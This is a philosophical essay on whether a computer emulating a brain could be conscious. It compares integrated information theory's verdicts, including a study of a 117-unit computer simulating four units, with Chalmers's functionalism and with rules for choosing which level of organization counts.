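A critic who thinks that a shared processor disrupts the brain's pattern of cause and effect needs a rule for deciding which parts of a machine to count, and integrated information theory (IIT) provides one. Like Chalmers's view, IIT implies that material doesn't matter in itself and that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, but it leads to the opposite conclusion about an ordinary computer running a brain automaton. In *Consciousness* (2015), Giulio Tononi, who proposed the theory, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch considered a computer whose software simulates even the biophysics of the relevant neurons and synapses. They concluded that the computer would not be conscious, whatever program it ran.

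### From transitions to complexes

IIT starts from features that its proponents find in every experience. For example, an experience exists for its own subject, it is a single whole, and it has definite limits. The theory then requires a physical counterpart for each feature.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) defines a physical system as a set of units together with the probability of every next state given every present state. These probabilities describe what would happen if someone set the units to a given state, so they cover states the system never visits, as Chalmers's conditions do. A set of units has *cause-effect power* over itself if its present state raises the probability of some of its own past and future states above chance. The calculation treats everything outside the set as background and holds it at its present values.

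To find out whether the set is one thing or several, we cut connections within it and replace the missing signals with random ones. Suppose the present state leads to a particular next state with probability a, and the cut reduces this to b. The cut then costs

a × log₂(a / b)

There is a similar calculation for past states. The set's integrated information, φ, is the smaller of the two results for the cut that makes the least difference relative to its size.

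Suppose we build the two-component automaton from two units, x and y, with a wire in each direction, and hold the input u at 0. Each unit then copies the other. From (0, 0), the next state is certain to be (0, 0). If we cut the wire from y to x, x's next state becomes random, the probability of (0, 0) falls to 1/2, and the loss is 1 × log₂(2) = 1 bit. Cutting the other wire loses the same amount. Since every cut loses information, φ is above zero and the two units form a whole.

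In the recoded version, with the rules p′ = p XOR q and q′ = q XOR u, p has no influence on q. Cutting q off from p's signals therefore changes nothing, and φ is zero. IIT counts this version as two separate systems, although it counts the first machine as one.

Many overlapping sets of units can have a positive φ. According to the *exclusion postulate*, only the one with the highest φ is a *complex*, the theory's name for something that has experiences. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues, a pair of units has a φ of 0.17, one of the two alone has 0.06, and the pair plus a third unit has 0.13. The pair is therefore a complex, and the other two sets have no experiences of their own. The same rule fixes the grain, so units may be single transistors or larger groups, and time steps may be short or long, depending on which choice gives the highest φ.

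A second number, Φ, measures how much experience a complex has. It adds up the ways in which subsets of the complex constrain one another, and it depends heavily on how the units are connected. Albantakis and colleagues compare several networks of six units. When the other units interact through a single bottleneck unit, the network breaks up into a pair and four single units. A ring in which each unit copies the one before it is a complex with a Φ of 7.65, while a network with varied cross-connections is a complex with a Φ of 6,747.

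### A computer that simulates four units

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies integrated information theory to a tiny but complete stored-program computer that simulates a target system of four binary units, P, Q, R and S. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the results.

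The computer has 117 binary units. Data registers P′, Q′, R′ and S′ hold the present state of the simulation. Program and instruction registers contain a transition table with a row for each of the target's 16 states. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among many signals, combines the present state with the table to get the next state. Buffer units then hold the result until a clock allows the data registers to change at the end of the eight-update cycle.

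This computer appears to meet Chalmers's conditions for implementing the target's CSA. Each component of the target has its own register, and the stored table covers all 16 states, so the transitions are correct even for unvisited states. IIT's measures nevertheless differ greatly between the two machines.

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per step of the target | 1 | 8 |
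| φ of the whole system | Above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | One, containing all four units | 24 small ones |
| Φ | High for its size | At most 6 in each complex |
| After a change of target | Structure changes substantially | Structure stays simple and much the same |

A computer can easily have a φ of zero. A clock normally drives the other parts without any of them driving it, so blocking signals from those parts to the clock makes no difference. The same is true of a stored program that never alters itself. We could leave such parts out of the set, but Marshall and colleagues report that the rest of this computer still divides into 24 small complexes. According to IIT, each would have some minimal experience, but none would have an experience like the target's, and together they would not form one larger mind.

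For the comparison in the last row, Findlay and colleagues had the computer simulate another four-unit system, which follows Rule 110. Under this rule, the next value of each cell in a row depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. So if IIT is right, any experiences the computer has depend on its circuits and hardly at all on its program.

Marshall and colleagues argue that a larger computer of the same design could simulate any system but would still be fragmented. Findlay and colleagues are slightly more cautious about brains. They conclude that a computer could simulate our behaviour, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain", without replicating our experience.

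Many people will find it hard to accept that, under the theory, the six-unit network with a Φ of 6,747 would have over a thousand times as much consciousness as any part of the 117-unit computer. If the fragments stay as simple as Marshall and colleagues expect, enlarging the computer until it could emulate a person would hardly change the comparison.

### What the automaton leaves out

IIT 4.0 contains a related example that is easy to mistake for an objection to Chalmers. Albantakis and colleagues describe three devices that count eight coins and then open a gate. Each has three binary units and passes through eight overall states. The devices' states correspond one to one, but their units are wired differently. In the state they examine, the first device has a Φ of 21.01 and the second 3.64. In the third, influence runs only from one unit to the other two, so φ is zero and the device splits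 into two complexes.

These devices are equivalent as finite-state automata but not as CSAs, because their individual units follow different rules. Chalmers's principle therefore doesn't imply that they have the same experiences. The example counts against the view that only behaviour, or the overall sequence of states, matters. Integrated information theory does conflict with Chalmers's view of the 117-unit computer, because that computer and its target share a CSA.

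IIT separates the two machines because it starts with every unit and every update, whereas a mapping from the computer to the CSA ignores the clock, the buffers and everything that happens between step boundaries. If we consider only the four data registers and hold the rest of the computer at its present values, the registers have no effect on one another, because P′ can influence Q′ only through the multiplexer and the buffers. *Shannon information and integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2024) describes interactions that pass through the background as "extrinsic", which means that they don't count towards what the system is for itself. On this theory, it therefore matters that the registers interact through the processor.

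But φ and Φ are calculated only from transition probabilities. If we treated the four data registers as the units and eight updates as one step, and let the rest of the machine run normally, we would get the same transition table as the target's, and therefore the same φ and Φ. The theory's conclusion about the computer therefore depends on its reasons for ruling out that choice of units.

### Could a virtual neuron be a unit?

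Units in IIT can be large. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi showed in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* that a system can have a higher Φ when we treat groups of its parts as black boxes and consider only their inputs and outputs. If human consciousness depends on neurons, IIT must allow large units, since neurons consist of many smaller parts.

Marshall and colleagues say that the 117-unit computer still fails to match its target when they treat it this way, because the groups that qualify as units don't line up with the parts that do the simulating, and because the machine's bottlenecks prevent any complex from having a high Φ.

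The test for a large unit comes from *Intrinsic Units* (Marshall and three co-authors, 2024). As Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) explain in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, a group must be "maximally irreducible within", which roughly means that it has a higher φ than any smaller system inside it. This is required because a conscious whole shouldn't consist of units that lack the kind of unity the theory requires of the whole.

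A virtual neuron on an ordinary computer would have great difficulty qualifying as a unit. Suppose the computer stores a neuron's voltage in 32 memory cells. Most of the time, each cell only maintains its own value. Because no cell affects any other, separating them changes nothing, and the group has a φ of zero. We could enlarge the group to include the processor's arithmetic circuits, which do make one bit affect another. But every virtual neuron uses the same circuits, and separate units presumably can't share parts.

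A one-bit variable avoids the first problem, since a single memory cell may qualify as a unit, but it still affects other variables only through shared machinery. The components of a virtual machine therefore seem to fail the theory's requirements on any host that stores values in one place and changes them in another. They might meet the requirements on a host that gave each neuron its own closely connected circuit, but then there would be little reason to call the neurons virtual.

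Revising the theory's mathematics can also change its results about grain. *Intrinsic Units* includes a pair of units that both tend to switch on after both have been on. Otherwise, each switches on with a probability of about p. With p at 0.05, treating the pair as one large unit gave a higher φ than treating it as two small ones. Mayner and colleagues repeated the calculation with a revised measure and found that the large unit has the higher φ only if p is above 0.096, so the result at 0.05 is reversed.

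### Neuromorphic chips and noise

IIT allows for consciousness in some other kinds of hardware. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) describes an artificial silicon brain that meets all of the theory's requirements and has a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's. Under the theory, such a brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of IIT, reports that Tononi and Koch also distinguish a neuromorphic device with brain-like connections from an emulation on a conventional computer.

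Neuromorphic chips may not all pass. The shared circuits on TrueNorth and Loihi look like the kind of bottleneck that breaks up the 117-unit computer. BrainScaleS-2, with its separate analog circuits, is a better candidate. Marshall and colleagues suggest using BrainScaleS hardware for tests that would model a neuromorphic computer, have it simulate a target, and compare the computer's structure with the target's. They warn that the calculation will be harder than for a conventional machine, whose bottlenecks allow computational shortcuts.

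The 2026 revision by Mayner and colleagues complicates the comparison by requiring a system to have more than one possible next state. It limits φ to at most −log₂(a), where a is again the probability of the next state that the system specifies. If that state is certain, a is 1 and the limit is zero. The x and y units discussed above always follow their rules, so they no longer have positive φ.

The same should apply to Findlay and colleagues' study, whose Boolean units are also deterministic. At the finest grain, the target and the computer would then both score zero, so they would no longer differ. Larger units can still have alternatives when their parts are nearly deterministic, so the revision doesn't settle what happens at coarser grains. Marshall and colleagues plan to include randomness in both the target and the neuromorphic computer.

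If this revision is right, IIT also differs more from Chalmers's view. Chalmers uses noise only to excuse small mismatches between a brain and an automaton, but on the revised measure a system needs some indeterminacy at the relevant grain to have any experience.

### Does only the maximum count?

The 117-unit computer as a whole has a φ of zero, so it would not count as conscious even without exclusion, when every set with a positive φ would be conscious. Exclusion matters if some coarser grouping of a computer's states has the brain's organization and a substantial φ, but an overlapping set or a finer grain has a higher φ.

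Albantakis and colleagues base the postulate on the definite limits of experience. Your visual experience includes both sides of the scene in front of you but not the wall behind your head. They infer that the physical basis of the experience must have definite limits too, and choose among candidates for that basis by the principle that what exists is what exists the most.

The inference is weak because an experience can have definite limits without being the only experience that involves those neurons. You can't tell from what you see whether a slightly larger set of neurons has a slightly different experience. The principle about what exists the most is an addition to the theory, and Albantakis and colleagues defend it as a good explanation rather than as something introspection reveals.

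The five conditions that Kanai and Ma set for real divisions in a system don't include a competition of this kind. A computer's registers could meet them at one level while its transistors met them at another. The conditions also don't require each grouped state to belong to an integrated piece of hardware, as long as it has a lawful causal role. Kanai and Ma can therefore answer IIT's verdict by saying that an analysis of hardware elements describes the host's organization, and that the guest may have a different organization that is just as real.

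A defender of exclusion can answer that dropping it would produce far too many minds. A brain contains an enormous number of overlapping sets of neurons, many of them presumably integrated to some degree, and each of these would have its own experiences. This is a good reason to want some limit, but it doesn't show that the limit should be the highest φ.

### Replacing neurons again

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses variations on the gradual replacement of neurons with chips to criticize IIT's rejection of functionalism. The simplest version is compatible with IIT, because the theory can allow the experience to remain the same if each chip has its own circuits, connects to the same neighbours as the neuron it replaced and responds with the same probabilities.

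The difficulty arises when the replacements share a processor. Suppose a conventional computer replaces more and more of a person's neurons and sends the correct signals to those that remain. The person behaves as before. But if the replaced neurons are no longer part of the complex, the person's experience must shrink or change, as it would for Joe at the basketball game.

It might also change suddenly. In the earlier example, the pair of units had a φ of 0.17 and the larger set had 0.13. If small changes gradually lowered the pair's φ while the larger set's stayed the same, the larger set would become the complex as soon as the pair's φ fell below 0.13. Under exclusion, a tiny physical change could therefore replace one subject of experience with another.

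IIT offers a reason why people might not notice a loss. Albantakis and colleagues predict that someone will be unaware that anything is missing if part of their main complex is completely inactive and unable to respond. But the lost part then no longer contributes to what the person says, whereas the person with the computer would keep giving detailed descriptions of colours they no longer saw.

Shanahan also points to tensions in the theory's treatment of self-knowledge. An emulation of an IIT researcher illustrates how they arise. It would examine its supposed experience, declare certain features of it immediate and irrefutable, and write the same papers as the original. According to the theory, it would have no such experience. The human researcher can reply that their certainty comes from a real experience, but the emulation would give the same reply.

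### How well supported is the theory?

Marshall and colleagues present several facts about the brain as evidence for IIT. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but isn't essential to consciousness, which fits IIT because the cerebellum is divided into weakly connected modules. During some seizures, neurons fire together on a large scale and people lose consciousness, which fits IIT's requirement that a conscious system have many different possible states. Proponents also cite the perturbational complexity index, a clinical measure that uses the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse to distinguish conscious people from unconscious ones.

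This is decent evidence that consciousness in brains goes with activity that is both varied and connected. It is much weaker evidence for IIT, since Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that proponents of newer theories also claim to explain this balance. Researchers can calculate Φ exactly only for systems of a few units, so nobody has measured it for a human brain.

More direct tests have had mixed results. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment with 256 participants that proponents of IIT and global workspace theory had helped to design. Some activity at the back of the cortex lasted as long as the image was shown, as IIT predicted. But the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony that IIT also predicted within that region. The results also challenged global workspace theory. That year, a group of critics argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that IIT's core claims are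 untestable even in principle, and Tononi and others replied in the same journal.

The theory's conclusion about computers depends especially on its rules about units and exclusion, which existing evidence hardly tests. Those rules have some testable consequences for brains. For instance, the theory predicts that the size and time scale (the "grain") of the units with the highest φ should match the fineness of conscious perception. If neuroscientists confirmed this, we would have a reason to take the rule about grain seriously. Applying it to a computer would still be an extrapolation. As the unfolding argument implies, we couldn't check it by asking the emulation, because the emulation would give the same answers whichever grain counted.

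## Which level's organization counts?

A computer running a brain emulation has many organizations at once, including those of its circuits, its processor, an interpreter and the brain automaton. Someone who thinks that minds depend on organization has to say which of these can support a mind.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* defines the "critical level" as the coarsest description that keeps everything relevant to consciousness. A coarser description would lump together systems that differ in consciousness, and a finer one would add details that make no difference. For a computational functionalist, who thinks that consciousness depends on a system's algorithms, the critical level is the algorithm. But the interpreter and the processor's cycle of fetching and executing instructions are algorithms too, so we still need a rule for choosing among the organizations of one machine.

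### Every level the machine implements

Chalmers has the most permissive rule. One physical system implements many automata, and he counts them all. On his view, each gives rise to a mind if it is of a kind that suffices for a mind.

The brain automaton therefore counts, and so does the processor's own organization. The processor would have a mind of its own only if fetching and executing instructions were enough for one, and there is no reason in Chalmers's argument to think that they are.

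The reason for the rule is that implementation is a matter of fact, and one fact about a machine doesn't make another false. The main difficulty with the rule is that one machine may then have several minds.

### Only the best level

IIT's exclusion postulate avoids that result by allowing only the candidate with the highest φ to have experiences. Kanai and Ma mention that a rule of this kind could use effective information instead. To calculate it, we set a system to each of its states equally often and measure how many bits of information its next state gives us about the state we set.

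In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues used effective information in a theory of "causal emergence". They compared different ways of grouping a system's states and picked the one with the most effective information. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel explains why a coarse grouping can have more of it than a fine one. Random thermal motion affects which ions cross a neuron's membrane, so an incoming signal can't determine exactly which ones will, but it may be enough to make the neuron fire. A coarse description that records only whether the neuron fires leaves out this noise.

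Hoel's theory is about causation, not minds, but we can apply it to the one-processor host. Suppose the input u stays at 0 and the stored program never changes. The cells x, y and t and the five positions of the program counter then give 8 × 5 = 40 states. At every position, one of the three cells makes no difference to what the guest does next. For example, x is irrelevant just before the instruction x := y, which overwrites it. Ignoring the irrelevant cell at each position leaves 20 states, each a combination of the guest's state and the position in the cycle.

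| Description of the host | States | Effective information | Share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cells and the counter | 40 | 4.72 bits | 0.89 |
| The guest's state and the counter | 20 | 4.32 bits | 1 |

In the detailed description, the next state has eight possible combinations of cell values after two of the instructions and only four after the other three, so the effective information is

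log₂(5) + (3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 3) / 5 = 4.72 bits

In the coarser description, every state has exactly one predecessor and one successor. This gives log₂(20) = 4.32 bits, the maximum for 20 states.

The detailed description therefore has the higher total but a lower share than the guest's description. Hoel's newer theory uses scores like the share, which combine how reliably a cause produces its effect (sufficiency) with how far the effect requires that particular cause (necessity). Before the instruction x := y, the full contents of the cells are sufficient for the next state but not necessary, because a different value of x would have led to the same result. The contents of y and t alone are both sufficient and necessary.

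The total also depends on details that don't affect the guest. If the processor scrambled the irrelevant cell at every tick, the detailed description's effective information would fall to 4.32 bits, the same as the other description's, while the guest ran exactly as before. It would be strange for bits the emulated brain never uses to affect whether it has a mind.

The newer theory also no longer picks a single level. It follows a path from the finest description to coarser ones and measures how much each adds to the score. In the example, the guest's description adds 0.11, which brings the score to its maximum, so still coarser descriptions can't add anything. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, find that even simple systems have a hierarchy of contributing scales, but that it usually includes only a small subset of the possible ones. A theory can therefore allow several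 levels without allowing nearly all of them. The number of possible levels is large even for a system with eight states, which can be grouped in 4,140 ways.

If several scales contribute to what a system does, the claim that only one of them counts for consciousness needs a further reason. In integrated information theory (IIT), only the scale with the most integrated information counts. The theory's premise that experience has definite limits supports this only weakly.

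### Only the most fundamental description

In *The (lack of) mental life of some machines* (2012), Fekete and Edelman point out that matter is organized at many scales of space and time, so anyone who ties a machine's mental life to its organization needs a principle for choosing among the levels. They add that the system itself must determine which level counts, because a machine's mental life can't be up to an outside observer.

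Chalmers could accept this, since an observer doesn't decide which automata a machine implements. A stricter requirement would be that the brain's network must be the machine's unique, intrinsic and most fundamental description. An ordinary computer clearly fails this requirement, because its circuits are more fundamental than its virtual neurons and could also run unrelated software.

A network of neurons isn't the most fundamental description of a brain either, because neurons consist of molecules and molecules consist of atoms. If we dismissed an emulated brain because its network of neurons isn't the most fundamental description of the computer, we would have to dismiss the original brain too.

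One might drop the word "fundamental" and rely on uniqueness instead, since a brain's cells form one particular network, whereas a computer can run almost anything. But changing a computer's program changes the physical state of its memory, much as changing a brain's network changes its synapses. Brains can also implement various computations, as Chalmers notes, when people consciously follow rules. Someone doing long division in their head is running a small automaton whose components are digits, while their neurons still form their own network.

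A better reason to treat neurons differently is that, as noted earlier, they produce their own effects and virtual neurons don't. But this reason doesn't depend on how fundamental the parts are.

Rules that pick the best level can also favour neurons without being arbitrary. Molecules are noisy, so the causal relationships between neurons can be more reliable than those between molecules. Engineers have already removed most of the noise from a digital computer's circuits, so moving to a higher level adds less reliability.

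### Every level that follows its own rules

When a computer executes the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b and not on what individual electrons are doing. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses this independence to define software-like levels in any system, including natural ones. The paper, co-authored by the biological naturalist Anil Seth, doesn't claim that such levels have minds, but its definition suggests the rule that a level counts if it is closed under its own dynamics.

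Let X be the detailed history of a system and Z a coarser history derived from it. Z is *informationally closed* if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

where I is the number of bits that one thing gives us about another. In other words, if we know the past at the coarse level, the finer details don't help us predict the coarse future. The number of neurons firing in the fly model isn't closed in this way, because the same number of spikes can have different effects depending on which neurons fire.

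Rosas and colleagues define *causal closure* by grouping detailed histories that lead to the same probabilities for the coarse future, then grouping coarse histories in the same way. A coarse level is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one, since every difference that matters to the coarse future is then visible at that level. They prove that causal closure is equivalent to informational closure. They warn that we can infer the effects of interventions from the calculation only if we have observed the whole system.

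The guest's description of the one-processor host passes this test, because the cells it ignores never affect what the guest does next. A description of a brain in terms of neurons may not pass as fully. If a few ion channels opening at random can tip a neuron into firing, molecular details help predict its spikes. Engineers design digital computers to prevent similar effects. A closure rule would therefore be more likely to exclude the neurons than the guest.

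One drawback of closure as a rule about minds is that it doesn't select a single level. The program counter by itself is closed, and so is the whole host. Rosas and colleagues show that a system's closed levels form a lattice, a branching hierarchy in which some levels are coarser versions of others. The top level is trivial, with only one state.

A more serious problem is that closure doesn't depend on how a level is divided into parts. With u held at 0, x repeats every two steps, so anyone who has seen two successive values of x can predict the rest without looking at y. So x forms a closed level by itself, although it is only half of the guest. The recoded automaton with components p and q is closed whenever the original is, because their states correspond one to one. Chalmers ties experience to the pattern of interaction among parts, so closure could supplement his conditions but not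 replace them.

Emergence can also be defined by novelty, and *Emergence* (2025), a review of the wider subject, finds it unclear how novelty relates to closure. A closed level can be predicted and controlled without reference to the level below, yet have no property that would surprise someone who understood that lower level.

### Leaving the choice open

Kanai and Ma call this the grain-selection problem and don't try to solve it. Their conditions for real divisions in a system can hold at several grains at once, and they allow that a system may be conscious at more than one of them. They suggest integrated information, effective information and the study of mechanisms as possible ways to choose a grain, and expect experiments guided by theories of consciousness to help.

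Kanai and Ma criticize arguments from IIT against conscious computers for usually starting with hardware elements as the units, which they think brings in an outsider's view of the machine. A unit might instead be a combination of elements, such as a weighted sum, as when the stored binary number abcd is 8a + 4b + 2c + d. A defender of IIT can reply that the theory has its own test for units, which virtual neurons seem to fail, so the choice of hardware elements doesn't simply reflect an outsider's view.

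Kanai and Ma say that leaving the grain open doesn't affect their theorem, which applies once a grain is fixed. This is correct, but leaving the grain open limits what we can conclude from the theorem. If several grains count, a computer that shares the brain's organization at the level of neurons has the brain's experience at that level, and it may have other experiences at other levels. If only one grain counts and it isn't the level of neurons, the shared organization doesn't guarantee that the computer has the brain's experience.

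The rules give the following results for an ordinary computer running a brain automaton, and for a brain.

| Rule | The brain automaton | The host apart from its guest | A brain's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every implemented level counts (Chalmers) | Counts | Counts, but probably lacks the organization of a mind | Count |
| Only the level with the highest φ counts (IIT) | Doesn't count | Small parts of the hardware count, with minimal experiences | Count if no other grain has a higher φ |
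| Only the most fundamental description counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, because circuits consist of atoms | Don't count |
| Every closed level counts (adapted from Rosas and colleagues) | Counts | Counts, but probably lacks the organization of a mind | Count if molecular noise doesn't matter |
| Any level with real divisions may count (Kanai and Ma) | May count | May count | May count |

### Two minds in one brain

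If more than one organization can count, a single physical system might have more than one mind. Shagrir's *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds* (2012) argues that Chalmers's theory of implementation is consistent with the laws of nature permitting a physical system with two different, entire minds.

A gate with three voltage levels is a standard illustration of how one device can implement two automata. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. If we count only high voltages as 1, the gate computes AND. If we count both medium and high voltages as 1, it computes OR. Both descriptions hold for all nine input combinations, and neither grouping looks contrived.

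Building a brain this way is harder. Many neurons inhibit others, so a brain automaton needs something like an inverter, which swaps 0 and 1. No inverter with three voltage levels fits both groupings, because a medium input is 0 under one and 1 under the other, so the output would have to be both high and low. An accidental second mind is also extremely unlikely. For an automaton with a thousand components of ten values each, Chalmers estimates that an arbitrary set of physical states has less than a one in (10^1000)^(10^1000) chance of making all the right transitions.

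But Shagrir's argument requires only that this be possible, and a designer could arrange it deliberately. The encrypted host with two keys, for example, ran two guests in the same numbers. Shagrir thinks this possibility challenges Chalmers's view because it raises problems about knowledge, undermines the assumption that the mental supervenes on the physical, and casts doubt on the claim that the view provides a foundation for the computational science of the mind.

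The challenge about supervenience seems answerable. Supervenience means that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Two minds in one brain are compatible with this, because the brain's physical state determines which automata it implements, and therefore which minds it has, so a physically identical brain would have the same two. Chalmers only has to stop speaking of *the* mind of a physical system and ascribe each mind to the system relative to a particular automaton it implements, as he suggests.

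The problem about knowledge is harder to solve. If your neurons implemented a second mind under some other grouping, you couldn't discover it by introspection, and your friends might not notice it by listening to you. A neuroscientist who found an automaton that explained everything you did couldn't be certain that your experience depended on that one rather than another. This is uncomfortable, but it isn't evidence that Chalmers is wrong, because nothing guarantees that we can count the minds in a brain.

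Brains may raise the same problem even when no computer is involved. Blackmon (2016) argues in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions* that if minds depend only on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains, then a typical human brain has many minds at once. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one of a patient's cerebral hemispheres, and some of these patients still function, though with impairments. If the remaining hemisphere can support a mind alone, and only its intrinsic properties matter, it is hard to explain why it didn't support one before the operation.

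One reply is that the operation changes the remaining hemisphere, which no longer receives signals from the other. Another is to adopt a rule like exclusion, under which the hemisphere had no mind of its own before the operation because it belonged to something with a higher φ. But then whether the hemisphere has a mind depends partly on what it is connected to, and not only on its intrinsic properties.

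### Counting copies

It can be hard to count how many times a computer implements a single brain automaton. Campero and colleagues list "slicing problems" among the objections to digital consciousness. According to this objection, multiple realizability, the idea that different physical systems can realize the same mind, conflicts with the unity of experience. Suppose that every wire and transistor in a computer is so thick that either half could do the job alone. If we imagine dividing the computer lengthwise, each half implements the brain automaton, and so does the whole. There are then three implementations under Chalmers's definition, but it seems odd to conclude that thickening the wires increases the number of people.

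Rosas and colleagues discuss a system with two components that always mirror each other. They treat the components as copies of one process, although each is a closed level. Counting minds this way would give the thick computer one mind, but it would also give only one mind to two separate computers running the same emulation in step. Kanai and Ma think that two physically distinct systems contain two instances of the conscious process, just as two similar brains don't make one person.

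Perhaps whether the halves count as one system or two depends on whether someone could change a value in one half without changing it in the other. In the thick wires, the halves are in electrical contact, so a voltage applied to one spreads to the other. This test would explain why two separate computers differ from one thick one, but it leaves borderline cases. If an engineer gradually insulated the halves from each other, there might be no exact moment at which one subject became two.

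A finer and a coarser description of the same brain pose less of a problem. If your neurons and your molecules both have an organization that suffices for your experience, we needn't conclude that you have two minds. The coarser organization is part of the finer one, and the experience is the same under both descriptions, so nothing would distinguish a second mind from the first.

### The demon and its guest

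A host and its guest may have entirely different organizations, so they are not related in this way. Suppose the single demon who does the work of every neuron memorizes all the slips of paper and calculates in its head. Chalmers thinks the demon would no more share the emulated brain's experiences than it would share the experiences of an ant that had crawled into its skull. In both cases, two computational systems occupy one physical space.

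The comparison with an ant is imperfect because we could remove the ant without changing the demon's brain, whereas the memorized emulation consists of the demon's own memories and calculations. Someone might say that if the emulated brain tastes coffee, the demon must too, because all the activity is the demon's.

But the two systems have access to different things. The demon can report that neuron 5,000 has just fired and that the work is tedious, but not how coffee tastes, because it can't learn from its calculations what the firing is like for anyone. The emulated person can describe the taste but knows nothing about the tedium, since the demon's mood isn't an input to the brain automaton. If we identify subjects by what they can notice, remember and report, the demon and the emulated person are two subjects, even though both are in the demon's head.

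This also weakens one of Searle's arguments. He replied to his critics that the person in the Chinese room could memorize the rule book and still not understand Chinese. The person wouldn't understand Chinese, but something else in the person's head might. A principle like exclusion would rule that out if the person's own mind had the higher φ, because a second mind couldn't overlap with it.

Unlike the demon, an ordinary computer serving as the host probably has no mind of its own. An emulated person can say "I am cold" without contradiction even though the processor may be running at 80 degrees, because "I" refers to the guest. The guest has no information about the processor's temperature unless someone connects a sensor to its inputs.
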